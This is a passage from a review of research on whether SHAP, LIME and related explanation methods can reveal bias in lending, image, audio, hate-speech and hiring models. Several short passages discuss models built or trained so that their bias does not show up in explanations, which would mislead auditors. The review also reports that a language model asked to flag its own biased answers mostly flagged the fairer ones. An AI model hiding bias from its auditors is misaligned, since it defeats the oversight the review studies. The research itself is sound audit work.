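They do not show that a person could notice the problem. No people took part in the experiment, and Cardozo and colleagues observe that the heatmaps of those unrelated pictures had no obvious feature a human could use. The signal was also unknown only in a limited sense, because the classifier had been trained on explanations from 140 models, each labelled as spurious or normal, and all the spurious ones relied on that same signal. A lender's auditor has one model and no such collection, and would need to know what to look for already in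 order to assemble one.

### Highlights on a watermark the model does not use

An experiment by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), reported in *Feature salience*, adds evidence on false alarms and includes a version of SHAP. They trained models to tell cats from dogs, using three versions of the training data. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on half of the pictures of each animal, and in the third it did not appear at all. The watermark therefore helped to predict the dog label only in the first version.

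The researchers applied five attribution methods to the models, including Gradient SHAP, which estimates SHAP values from gradients. All five highlighted the watermark, whichever data the model had learned from. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in how much importance the watermark's area received, while what the model had learned about watermarks explained at most 3 per cent. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model, produced similar pictures.

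Clark and colleagues therefore question a well-known success from 2019, in which a heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses and researchers concluded that the model relied on it. The model may well have relied on the watermark, but the highlight was weak evidence because it would probably have appeared even if the model had not.

Some of the highlighting was justified, even for models trained without watermarks. Their chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat fell from 90 to 85 per cent when most of the watermarks were on dogs, so the watermark did affect their outputs. But models trained with watermarks on half of each animal's pictures performed about the same, and the methods still highlighted the watermark. Such a highlight can give an auditor an idea worth testing, but they would have to remove the watermark and rerun the model to find out whether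 the model uses it.

### From images to tables

Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient methods on images and warn that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of data, so applying those findings to SHAP on tabular data is an inference. In one respect, an unnamed bias should be easier to spot in a table, because each column has a name and SHAP gives it a score. If a lending model relied on the branch where someone applied, "branch" would appear in the list, and an auditor might ask why. A pattern spread across several columns, such as a particular combination of blank answers, would be harder to spot, like the blurred background.

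Context-dependent bias creates a problem like the one behind the cause-for-concern measure. Suppose again that a lender deducts ten points from women who work irregular hours. Half of the applicants are women, and one in ten applicants of either sex works irregular hours. With the whole population as background data, marginal SHAP gives sex a score of −2.75 for the women who lose points and −0.25 for all other women. An auditor who reads the explanations for ten randomly chosen women has a 35 per cent chance of seeing only scores of −0.25, which would not suggest a ten-point penalty.

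An auditor with no specific bias in mind will probably start with the highest-scoring inputs, but the scores can mislead when inputs interact. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tested SHAP and LIME on artificial tables with 20 inputs. When the outcome was a linear function of five inputs, SHAP gave 16 per cent of its total score to the irrelevant ones. When the outcome depended mainly on products of inputs, and only six inputs mattered, SHAP gave the irrelevant ones 50 per cent and LIME gave them 63 per cent. Spreading the score evenly over all 20 inputs would have given them 70 per cent.

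This probably overstates the explainers' errors. Like the Bank of England staff, Katakam compared the scores with the rule that generated the data, but the neural network was right on only 84 per cent of new cases and may have used some of the irrelevant inputs. The test also included no planted spurious signal. Still, the test suggests that an auditor who investigates every high score will follow many false leads in the kind of model where context-dependent bias can arise.

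### People looking at loan decisions

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test with tabular data of whether explanations help people discover a bias nobody has named. In the study, 350 people judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately trained on data biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and several of the universities were women's colleges. Nobody mentioned fairness during the first ten cases.

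Some participants also saw an explanation with one bar for each input. The model was a logistic regression, and the bars came from its weights and the applicant's values. These bars were not SHAP scores, but marginal SHAP would give similar ones for such a simple model.

When the list included gender, people who saw the explanations rated the model as less fair than people who did not. When it included university instead, the explanations did not significantly change these ratings. To see the bias, a reader had to know which colleges were women's colleges. Goyal and colleagues then told some participants that the model was biased and which colleges had mostly female students. Participants who had both this information and the explanations were more likely to recognise the unfairness, and they accepted more women.

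Before that disclosure, participants who saw the explanations accepted fewer female applicants, whether the bias was direct or worked indirectly through the applicant's university. The researchers suggest that people used the explanations to rationalise the model's advice. If so, a reviewer could notice a bias and still act on it.

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested how SHAP and LIME displays affect the bias people perceive. They showed 438 participants seven decisions by a loan model trained on the census data, including different decisions for two applicants who differed only in sex. Each participant saw one of six displays and answered four questions about each decision, which gave a score for perceived bias. SHAP's force plot scored highest at 15.0, followed by LIME's bar chart at 14.2. SHAP's waterfall plot, which presents the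 same numbers as the force plot in a different arrangement, scored 12.6.

The lowest score, 10.5, went to a display that charts the result of a counterfactual test, showing how the prediction would change if one input changed and the rest stayed the same. The display contained the most direct evidence of the bias, but people had to work out the size of the effect themselves. When Kaufman and colleagues added explicit numbers in a later experiment, people perceived slightly more bias.

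This study is better evidence about confirming a bias than discovering one. After every decision, participants were asked whether the model included potentially discriminating factors, and sex was one of only five inputs. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that seeing sex among the inputs may have primed people to expect bias, and some participants thought that even a fairer version of the model discriminated. Every group saw some form of explanation, so the results do not show how much bias people would have perceived from the decisions alone.

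People have done worse when the bias has no label. Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, asked 40 people to compare heatmaps from fair and biased face-recognition models. The biased models' training data showed either light-skinned or dark-skinned faces only from the front. When dark-skinned faces were limited to front views, participants preferred the fair model 52.8 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. When light-skinned faces were limited, they preferred the biased model 58.1 per cent of the time.

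Professional knowledge may not be enough to spot a bias either. Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* reports on an experiment with doctors diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Advice from a biased model made them less accurate, even when they could see explanations showing that the model relied on irrelevant information.

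### Searching many explanations at once

People in these studies looked at a few cases, one at a time. There is better evidence that explanations can reveal a bias nobody has named when explanations from many cases are combined. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that researchers have found unsuspected shortcuts by grouping similar heatmaps from a whole dataset, although most work still examines individual images.

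*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) tries a similar approach on sound recordings. The researchers trained five models on data in which a target sound always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. Four of the models learned to use the second sound. The model for liquid sounds, for example, had a recall of 0.85 when its test clips contained female speech and 0.58 when they did not.

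To explain each model, the researchers silenced short segments of a recording or replaced them with noise and measured how the output changed, much as LIME does. They kept the most important tenth of each clip. Six AI models described the retained sounds, and a language model picked out themes that recurred across 30 clips. A theme counted only if it appeared in descriptions by at least three of the six.

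Without being told which shortcut to look for, the system identified three of the four: laughter, male speech and speaking. For the fourth, in which a bird model had learned to use the sound of wind, it reported only "continuous sound". It did not report a clock for the model that was trained on dog and clock sounds together but had not learned to rely on the clock.

This is real discovery, although Bolaños and colleagues knew the right answers when they scored the results. An auditor would not know them, and would also have to deal with misleading themes. For an applause model trained without laughter, the list of themes included "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion", and "explosion" was a misdescription of the applause. The method also keeps only themes that recur within a class, so it could easily miss a shortcut that affects one case in a hundred.

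Another method, from *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), searches an image model's internal calculations for concepts without using any labels for the bias. Suppressing the concepts it found substantially improved accuracy for the worst-served group on two standard datasets. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap because it shows that changing those concepts changed the results. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have.

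None of these searches used tables of personal data. An auditor looking for discrimination usually knows which groups to check, because the law names the protected ones, but doesn't usually know which input or circumstance puts a group at a disadvantage. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) likewise takes the sensitive attributes as known and searches images for the visual cues connected with them.

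The same approach would help uncover the penalty for irregular hours. An auditor who collected the SHAP scores for sex from all the female applicants would find one woman in ten at −2.75 and the rest at −0.25. Comparing the two groups on the other inputs would then point to working hours, and a counterfactual test on the women at −2.75 would reveal the full ten-point penalty. The lender's model could still be biased if no such cluster appeared, because developers can build models whose bias does not show up in explanations.

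## Whether a method that finds one bias finds another

After an explanation method reveals a bias against women, an auditor may want to use it to look for bias by race or religion. Most experiments cannot show whether that would work, because they test explanations on only one bias, such as sex bias in lending. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 variants of explanation methods, including Kernel SHAP, on three kinds of bias in hate speech detection.

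### Measuring the effect of an identity word

Wang and colleagues used two public datasets of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. They kept comments that mentioned one of the groups they wanted to compare: Black or white people, women or men, and Christians, Muslims or Jews. They excluded comments with slurs, because a slur is a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic. They tested five language models, all small by current standards. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on labelled comments, and gave Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B written instructions.

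To measure bias in a single prediction, they replaced the words that identified the group with words for each of the other groups and ran the model again. They define individual unfairness as

$$IU(x)=\left|\,f(x)-\frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}f\bigl(x^{(g')}\bigr)\right|$$

Here f(x) is the probability the model assigns to its predicted label for comment x, g is the group the comment mentions, x^(g′) is the same comment rewritten for group g′, and |G| is the number of groups. Suppose a model assigns an 80 per cent probability that a comment about Muslims is toxic. If that probability falls to 60 per cent when the comment is rewritten to be about Christians and 70 per cent for Jews, the rewritten versions average 65 per cent and the individual unfairness is 15 points.

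This is a form of counterfactual test, but with three groups it can miss a bias. If the other two versions had scored 70 and 90 per cent, they would have averaged 80 and the individual unfairness would have been zero, even though each change of religion would have moved the output by 10 points.

Wang and colleagues then explained each prediction by scoring every token, which is a word or part of a word. For each comment, they took the score of the identity word, or the score furthest from zero if there were several identity words. They calculated the correlation between these scores and individual unfairness separately for each combination of group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute values of the correlations.

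The study tests for context-dependent bias because it does these calculations separately. Within each calculation, every comment mentions the same group and receives the same label. A method can do well only by giving the identity word an extreme score in comments where replacing it changes the output, and a different score in comments where replacing it barely changes the output.

### Kernel SHAP and the strongest methods

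The table gives the correlations for race in Civil Comments. BERT and the Qwen models represent each token as a list of numbers, so a gradient method produces one value for each number. The "size" versions combine these values so that positive and negative ones cannot cancel, while the "mean" versions average them.

| Method | How it scores a token | BERT | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | Masks the token and records how far the output moves | 0.66 | 0.26 |
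| Attention | Uses the weight that the model's attention mechanism puts on the token | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients, size | Adds up sensitivity to the token along a path from a baseline | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, size | Measures the output's sensitivity to the token | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | As above, but averaged | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Kernel SHAP | Estimates the token's Shapley value | 0.21 | 0.02 |
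| Gradient, mean | As above, but averaged | 0.06 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.66 accounts for a little under half of the variation in unfairness, and one of 0.21 for about 4 per cent. Kernel SHAP's 0.02 on Qwen3 4B is no better than chance, since unrelated numbers would give an average of about 0.025 in a test of this size. The race test had 4,000 comments, or about 1,000 for each combination of group and label. LIME was not among the 16 variants.

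The sign of the scores could explain part of Kernel SHAP's weakness. Suppose an identity word raises the output in one comment, lowers it by the same amount in another and has no effect in a third. Its scores might be +0.2, −0.2 and 0, and the individual unfairness 10, 10 and 0 points. The correlation between them is zero, but it would be perfect without the signs. However, Occlusion reached 0.62 on BERT with its signs kept, so the signs alone probably do not explain a result as low as 0.21.

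A more likely cause is that Wang and colleagues ran the model too few times when computing Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP took 0.14 seconds per comment on BERT and 1.4 seconds on Qwen3 4B, while Occlusion took 0.33 and 4.2 seconds. Occlusion needs about one run per token, so Kernel SHAP probably used fewer runs than there were tokens, which would make its estimates very noisy. The result is good evidence against this quick version of Kernel SHAP but much weaker evidence against Shapley values.

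Even exact Shapley values would have been at some disadvantage, because they average a word's effect over versions of the comment in which many other words are missing. Wang and colleagues judged the methods by individual unfairness, which compares versions of a comment that differ only in the identity word. Occlusion also changes only that word, so it resembles the standard.

The good results for gradient size may partly reflect how certain the model was. If replacing a word shifts the log-odds by 0.2, a prediction at 50 per cent moves by about 5 points, and a prediction at 99 per cent moves by only about 0.2 points. The gradient of a probability also shrinks as the model becomes more certain. A high score might therefore reflect an uncertain prediction, which many words could change, more than a special reliance on the identity word.

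The scores could still be useful for screening. When Wang and colleagues flagged the half of Qwen3 4B's predictions with the largest gradient scores for race, that half had an average individual unfairness of 5.02 points, compared with 0.09 for the other half. Asking the model to identify its own biased answers worked much worse. Qwen3 4B flagged 86 of its 4,000 answers as influenced by racial bias, and those 86 were fairer on average than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from OpenAI, flagged 399 of the same 4,000 answers, and their average unfairness was 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the others.

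Scores that a program can use to detect bias may not help a person detect it. In a small study with 48 comments, people rated from explanations how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with individual unfairness at 0.43 when they saw Occlusion's absolute values and at 0.25 when they saw Kernel SHAP. The correlation was only 0.12 for a method that multiplies the gradient by the input and takes the magnitude of the result, although the same method had reached 0.49 in the automatic test on BERT. These differences are uncertain because the study used so few comments.

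Occlusion and the size-based gradient methods generally did well on race, gender and religion, and on both datasets. They also did well in an extra test of gender bias on a different task, judging the sentiment of tweets. A method that found one of these biases therefore usually found the others, provided that changing identity words triggered them. Changing the model mattered more. Attention rollout, a method that traces attention through the model's layers, had a correlation of 0.59 on BERT and 0.02 on Qwen3 4B for the same bias in the same dataset.

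### Choosing the fairest of several models

A lender or website choosing among several models may want the least biased one. Wang and colleagues made seven versions of BERT, one ordinary and six trained with different techniques for reducing bias, and four versions of Qwen3 4B with different instructions. They ranked the versions by the average absolute score of identity words in a validation set of 200 or 500 comments. They checked this ranking against average individual unfairness on separate test comments.

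No explanation method reliably ranked the versions correctly or identified the fairest. Wang and colleagues also ranked the versions by their individual unfairness on the validation comments, which gave a perfect ranking for the instructed models. This comparison favoured direct measurement, because the correct ranking was based on the same quantity, measured on different comments. But anyone with the list of identity words needed to rank models by their explanations can also measure individual unfairness directly, often with less computation.

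Wang and colleagues suggest that explanations can help identify unfair predictions within a model but not compare fairness between models, because the techniques for reducing bias also change the attributions. For example, a score of 0.3 might correspond to a 10-point change in one version's output and a 2-point change in another's. Higher scores would still indicate the less fair predictions within either version, but comparing average scores between versions would be misleading.

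They also tried to predict gaps between groups in accuracy, false positives (harmless comments labelled toxic) and false negatives (toxic comments missed). None of the explanation-based measures they tested did better than chance, but neither did measuring the same gaps directly on the validation comments, so this failure is little evidence against explanations. With 250 validation comments about each group and a model that is right about 78 per cent of the time, the difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 points. The seven versions of BERT had racial gaps in accuracy of between 0 and 3.1 points, too close to rank with so few comments.

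Individual unfairness is not a reliable measure of these gaps either. One of the techniques, which added copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped, reduced BERT's average individual unfairness for race from 3.17 points to 0.50, but the gap in false negatives between comments about Black people and comments about white people grew from 10.0 points to 18.5. An explanation method that closely tracked individual unfairness would have shown the improvement but not the larger gap in errors.

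### Training a model to rely less on identity words

Wang and colleagues also used explanations to reduce bias. They added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{debias}}$$

L_task measures errors in labelling the comments, L_debias is the model's average reliance on identity words as measured by an explanation method, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The experiments left out Kernel SHAP because training cannot easily adjust a model through it, so the results do not show whether SHAP would work for this purpose.

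The penalty consistently reduced the gap in false negatives, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. Its effect on other measures varied. The table shows how racial bias in BERT changed when the penalty used Integrated Gradients. For each row, Wang and colleagues chose the penalty strength that best balanced accuracy and that row's measure.

| Measure, in percentage points | Ordinary BERT | With penalty |
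|---|---|---|
| Gap in false negatives | 8.9 | 2.1 |
| Individual unfairness | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Gap in accuracy | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Gap in false positives | 1.0 | 3.3 |

Some of the other explanation methods gave better results, and combining the penalty with older techniques reduced individual unfairness almost to zero. But the results for these combinations do not include accuracy, which matters because a model that gave every comment the same probability would have an individual unfairness of zero.

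A developer who trains a model to have low scores for identity words might hide its bias from explanations without removing it. Wang and colleagues checked this by repeating their first test on versions of BERT trained with the penalty. Occlusion and most of the size-based gradient methods still identified the unfair predictions about as well as before. Attention did much worse, especially when the penalty itself had used attention, which suggests that an auditor should use a different explanation method from the one the developer trained against. The results are reassuring about ordinary training, but none of these versions was trained to deceive an auditor.

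### Bias that no listed word triggers

All of these tests use individual unfairness as the standard, and it covers only the effect of words on a list. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that hate speech detectors are biased against African-American English. Replacing "Black" with "white" in a comment leaves its dialect unchanged, so a model that penalised the dialect and ignored the identity word would have an individual unfairness of zero. An explanation method that highlighted the dialect would get no credit for it.

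The study also limited its test to comments that contained a word from the list and mentioned only one of the compared groups. A comment that referred to Muslims only by mentioning a mosque would be left out unless "mosque" was on the list. The study also cannot show how well explanations detect a bias that arises only when two of the groups appear in the same comment.

Wang and colleagues tested a shorter list. They measured unfairness with 222 words for each gender but looked only at the scores of a few pronouns, such as "he" and "her". The explanations detected gender bias almost as well as with the longer list. An incomplete list is therefore probably enough to detect a bias the auditor already has in mind, but not one that has no words on the list.

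### Removing features inside a language model

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared race, gender and education by looking for the parts of a language model responsible for stereotypes and then removing them. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google.

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a sum of many components, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can examine the text that activates a feature and can remove the feature by setting it to zero while the model runs.

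Shan and Mueller gave the model lists of eight names or professions and told it to write a label after each one. For names, the label was a race or a gender, and they counted correct answers as legitimate recognition. For professions, it was a race, a gender or a level of education. They measured bias in the answers about professions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$KL(P\,\|\,R)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

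where P(c) is the share of answers that gave label c and R(c) is a reference share. The reference was an equal split for race and gender, and official US figures on workers' education for education. With base-2 logarithms, which the size of the race figures implies, a profession that the model always labelled male would score 1, and a profession that it labelled male half of the time would score 0.

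They ranked features in two ways. The attribution ranking estimates how much a feature f contributes to the probability of the model's answer y:

$$IE(f)=\log p(y\mid f)-\log p\bigl(y\mid do(f=0)\bigr)$$

Calculating each feature's effect on the answer exactly would take a separate run for every feature, so they approximated it with Integrated Gradients. The correlation ranking measures how closely a feature's activity follows a label such as "Asian", whether or not the feature affects the answer. They then removed the top 100 features in each layer of the model and repeated the tasks.

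Each cell in the table shows the percentage change in bias, first for features ranked by attribution and then for features ranked by correlation.

| Task used to find the features | Race bias | Gender bias | Education bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race of names | −34, +24 | – | – |
| Race of professions | −23, +11 | – | +19, −8 |
| Gender of names | – | −6, −4 | – |
| Gender of professions | – | −3, +1 | +34, −2 |
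| Education of professions | −10, +3 | −10, −4 | +75, −31 |

Removing the top attribution features found on names reduced race bias by 34.2 per cent and gender bias by 6.1 per cent. The model still recognised names about as well as before, with accuracy falling from 94.9 to 92.9 per cent for race and rising from 87.3 to 88.0 per cent for gender. But removing the top attribution features for education raised education bias by 75.5 per cent, whereas removing the top correlation features reduced it by 30.7 per cent. A developer who had tested the attribution ranking only on race would not have known that it would make education bias worse.

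Removing the features reduced gender bias only slightly. The average bias was equivalent to the model giving a profession one gender 94 per cent of the time before the removal, and about 93 per cent afterwards. Removing features found on the education task reduced gender bias more than removing features found on the gender tasks did.

The results for race also differed between professions, which the average does not show. The model's answers became much less skewed for engineers and sheriffs but more skewed for janitors and carpenters. Shan and Mueller conclude that the model's racial stereotypes are specific to occupations. If so, removing features to reduce the bias for one profession can increase it for another.

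Education bias rose because the model began to answer "Bachelor" by default. Before the removal, it assigned teachers a bachelor's degree 75 per cent of the time and a master's 25 per cent, but afterwards it always assigned a bachelor's. The features with the highest attributions for education had apparently carried knowledge about what different jobs require, as well as any stereotypes. An attribution ranking cannot separate the two, because it measures only how much a feature supports the answer.

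The result also depends on how Shan and Mueller defined the biases. For race and gender, the reference is an equal split, so a model that lost its knowledge of professions and answered at random would show no bias. For education, the reference differs between professions, so the same loss could increase the measured bias. Some of the contrast between race and education may therefore come from the different references. The model still recognized names accurately after the removals, so they did not destroy its abilities in general, but this does not show that it kept its knowledge of professions.

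Most of the strongest attribution features had no obvious connection with race or gender and responded to things like dates, technical terms and computer code. Shan and Mueller think the model uses formal and technical language as a sign of competence and links competence to demographic groups. Alternatively, these may be general-purpose features whose removal disrupts many kinds of answer. Removing attribution features did reduce the output's fluency on a standard measure, by an average of 30 per cent, but by only 3 per cent for the features that reduced race bias most.

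The results changed with the output order and the model. When the model had to write the label before the name or profession, every removal increased race bias. In Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from the same family, removing attribution features cut gender bias by about 24 per cent but race bias by less than 4 per cent, and every method slightly increased education bias. This model recognised race from names only 62 per cent of the time, so its results are harder to interpret.

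Shan and Mueller tested the model on 240 sentences in which a pronoun's gender conflicts with the stereotype for an occupation. The model's accuracy at identifying whom the pronoun referred to rose from 70 to 80 per cent when they removed the attribution features, and to 79 per cent when they removed the correlation features. This is good evidence that both sets of features affect gender stereotyping outside the artificial lists, but the one-point difference is too small to show that either ranking is better.

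These experiments are only indirect evidence about whether SHAP can detect bias. They used Integrated Gradients, and they scored internal features rather than words in the prompt. They also measured the effect of removing features, but an explanation could correctly identify the source of a bias even if removing that source did harm. Still, the experiments suggest that a method's success with race should not count as evidence that it will work for education.

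### Whether explanations are equally faithful for every group

A method that can detect several kinds of bias might still describe the model less accurately for some people than for others. Researchers often measure this accuracy by fidelity. For a method like LIME, fidelity is the share of cases where the simple model it fits makes the same prediction as the model it explains. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) compared fidelity across groups in four tabular datasets and found differences of up to 7 per cent. Fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21 per cent lower than the overall average, so an auditor who checked only the average would have overestimated the quality of the explanations for those groups.

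*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) tested six explanation methods on three datasets and also looked at how stable and simple the explanations were. Differences between groups were more likely with complex, non-linear models, and more likely with SHAP and Integrated Gradients than with some other methods.

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, used LIME to investigate the causes of these disparities. They simulated 20,000 people in two groups and gave one input a different effect on the outcome in each group. The input's weight was always +0.5 in one group, while in the other it was −0.5 in a moderate version and −1.5 in an extreme one, so the same input helped one group and hurt the other.

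When a neural network was trained without group membership among its inputs, LIME's fidelity differed between the groups by 3.7 points in the moderate version and 27.6 points in the extreme one. With group membership included, the differences were 1.5 and 5.9 points. Reducing one group to 5 per cent of the training data never produced a difference of more than 1.6 points.

A plausible reason for the 27.6-point gap is that the other inputs in the simulation almost revealed group membership. The network could infer the group from them and learn a separate rule for each group, which produces a sharp bend that LIME's straight line cannot fit. When group is an input, LIME's formula has a term for it and can account for some of the difference. LIME was nearly equally faithful for both groups when the model was a logistic regression, which cannot represent the reversal by itself.

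The simulation is relevant to context-dependent bias because LIME's fidelity differed most between groups when an input's effect depended on the group. Leaving the protected attribute out of the model, as a lender might do to comply with the law, widened the gap. The result was less pronounced in real census income data, where the link between working hours and income differs between men and women. For a neural network, the gap in fidelity was 6.7 points without sex as an input and 7.8 points with it, so including sex slightly widened the gap, the opposite of what happened in the simulation.

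In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) looked for similar differences in explanations of language models' predictions. They applied six methods, including SHAP and LIME, to five models and scored the explanations on seven measures of faithfulness, simplicity and stability. In two of their four tasks, the model had to identify the gender in pairs of sentences identical except for gendered words. The other two were recognising stereotypes and predicting reoffending from COMPAS records rewritten as text.

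Of 5,040 combinations of task, model, method, measure and training run, 72 per cent showed a statistically significant difference between male and female texts. With no real differences, about 5 per cent would have. In 55 per cent, the difference was also what Dhaini and colleagues call considerable. That share was 59 per cent for SHAP, 57 per cent for LIME and 49 per cent for Integrated Gradients.

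"Considerable" is a generous word here, because it means that the averages for the two genders differed by at least a fifth of a standard deviation. At that threshold, the explanation for a random text from the better-served gender would score higher than one from the other gender only about 56 per cent of the time. The differences also did not consistently favour men or women.

Dhaini and colleagues trained two models from scratch on the matched sentences, which are balanced by gender, and the differences remained. They conclude that the explanation methods contribute to the problem. But a model can treat the genders differently even after training on balanced data. For example, it could answer "female" when a sentence contains a word such as "she" and "male" otherwise. It would label every sentence correctly, yet deleting "she" would change its answer while deleting "he" would not.

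One of the seven measures is how far the model's confidence falls when the highest-scoring words are deleted. For this model, the drop would be large for female sentences and close to zero for male ones, even if the explanations were perfect. Dhaini and colleagues' results fit this account, since the differences in faithfulness for a given model often ran in the same direction for all six methods.

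Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, compared explanations with human judgement instead. They used HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts in which people marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive. For each of eight target groups, they measured how highly SHAP and Integrated Gradients ranked the marked words, then took the difference between the groups with the best and worst results. Reducing bias in a model's predictions did not by itself remove this difference. Training the model to match the marked words and not to encode the target group reduced it substantially.

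This measures how plausible explanations are to people, not how faithful they are to the model. Suppose a model classifies a post as hateful because it contains the word "Muslim", while the annotators marked an insult elsewhere in the post. A faithful explanation would highlight "Muslim" and receive a low plausibility score. If this happened mainly with posts about Muslims, the gap in scores between groups would be evidence of bias in the model, not of a flaw in the explanations.

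Even a real difference in faithfulness would not show that a method misses more bias in one group. When Wang and colleagues compared their methods on BERT, Kernel SHAP was more faithful than attention by two standard measures, but its correlation with racial unfairness was 0.21, compared with 0.62 for attention. Faithfulness depends on the scores of all the words, while their test for bias used only the scores of identity words. To find out whether a method detects bias against Muslims as reliably as bias against Christians, an auditor would have to look at the correlation for each group separately.

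## What happens when the context is the surrounding text

A lender's model receives the same columns for every applicant, so an auditor can list the circumstances in which a bias might appear. A language model that screens job applications may also receive a job advert, a description of the company and instructions from a recruiter, and any sentence in them could change how the model treats a candidate's name. Some researchers have adapted SHAP to score the parts of a prompt, and others have measured how bias changes when the rest of the prompt changes. Few have done both, so much of what we can say about SHAP in this setting is inference.

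### Shapley values for a prompt

To apply SHAP to a prompt, an auditor divides the text into units, such as tokens, sentences or whole passages. They remove or replace different combinations of units, run the model on each result, and turn each answer into a number. They then apply the Shapley formula as before, with the units as the inputs. *TokenSHAP* (2024), an early method of this kind, samples only some of the combinations because a long prompt has too many to run.

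Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, score an answer by its similarity to the answer the model gives to the full prompt:

$$v(S)=\frac{E(R_S)\cdot E(R_N)}{\lVert E(R_S)\rVert\,\lVert E(R_N)\rVert}$$

R_S is the answer to a prompt containing only the units in S, and R_N is the answer to the full prompt. E is a separate model that converts text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The score is 1 if the two answers match and falls as their meanings diverge.

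Similarity suits open-ended questions but is a poor choice for a bias audit, because it measures how much an answer changed, not whom the change helped. An auditor of a hiring model would do better to score the probability that it offers an interview. The conclusion can also depend on which of two sensible outputs the auditor scores. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but recommended lower pay for her.

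The choice of units matters just as much. Suppose a model offers a woman an interview 50 per cent of the time when the prompt includes both her name and a description of the company, and 40 per cent of the time when either is missing. Her name then gets a different score in each of three analyses.

| Prompt and units | Score for the name | Score for the description |
|---|---|---|
| No company description; name is a unit | 0 | – |
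| Description always present; name is a unit | 10 | – |
| Name and description are both units | 5 | 5 |

All three scores are correct, but an auditor who ran only the first analysis would conclude that the name made no difference.

Deleting a name is also different from changing it. If the model treated anonymous candidates the same way it treats women, deleting a woman's name would have no effect, even if replacing it with a man's name lowered her chances. Deletion can trigger unrelated behaviour too. When Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues replaced the names in Japanese résumés with a placeholder, GPT-4o refused 42 per cent of the requests (*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, 2026).

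### Random answers and the Shapley guarantees

Language models usually generate words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Naudot and colleagues examine how this affects three properties of Shapley values: the scores add up to the total effect, inputs with equal effects get equal scores, and an input with no effect gets a score of zero.

With two units, a and b, the scores are

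$$\phi_a=\tfrac12[v(a)-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac12[v(a,b)-v(b)]$$

$$\phi_b=\tfrac12[v(b)-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac12[v(a,b)-v(a)]$$

Adding the two scores cancels v(a) and v(b) and leaves the total effect, v(a,b) − v(∅). But if the auditor reruns the model for every term, v(a) might be 0.6 in the first line and 0.8 in the second. The scores would then add up to 0.1 less than they should.

The other two properties hold only in a weak sense. Naudot and colleagues prove that a unit scores zero if adding it never changes the measured output. But when answers vary randomly, adding even an irrelevant word usually coincides with some change, so the word usually gets a small nonzero score.

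Their remedy is to run each combination once, store the result and reuse it. This restores all three properties for the stored results. It also saves time, since ten units need 1,024 runs instead of 10,240. But Naudot and colleagues warn that reusing results can make the model look less random than it is. If the output is a single yes or no, the stored answer is partly a matter of chance. Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise but can take many runs. To measure the difference between interview rates of 40 and 50 per cent to within 5 points, an auditor would need about 750 answers to each version of the prompt. The auditor can avoid most of this work if the model reports the probability of "yes".

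Methods that need less computation give up some of the guarantees. One removes a single unit at a time from the full prompt. In the example above, it would give 10 points to the name and 10 to the description, although together they add only 10. This double counting is a fault if the scores are supposed to add up to the total effect, but it shows the auditor how much the name matters in this prompt. Another method calculates Shapley values within a small window that moves along the text, leaving everything outside the window in place. It would give the same two scores if the name and the description were too far apart to share a window.

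Naudot and colleagues tested these methods on one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, by asking it to name an illness from four to ten symptoms. The stored version's results were closest to those of the version with fresh runs. They did not test for bias.

### Company details and selective hiring

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides some of the clearest evidence that surrounding text can change a hiring bias. Karvonen and Marks changed the names on about 110 real IT résumés to suggest candidates of different races and genders, then asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt also warned the model against bias in one of four wordings, and the main results average over the four.

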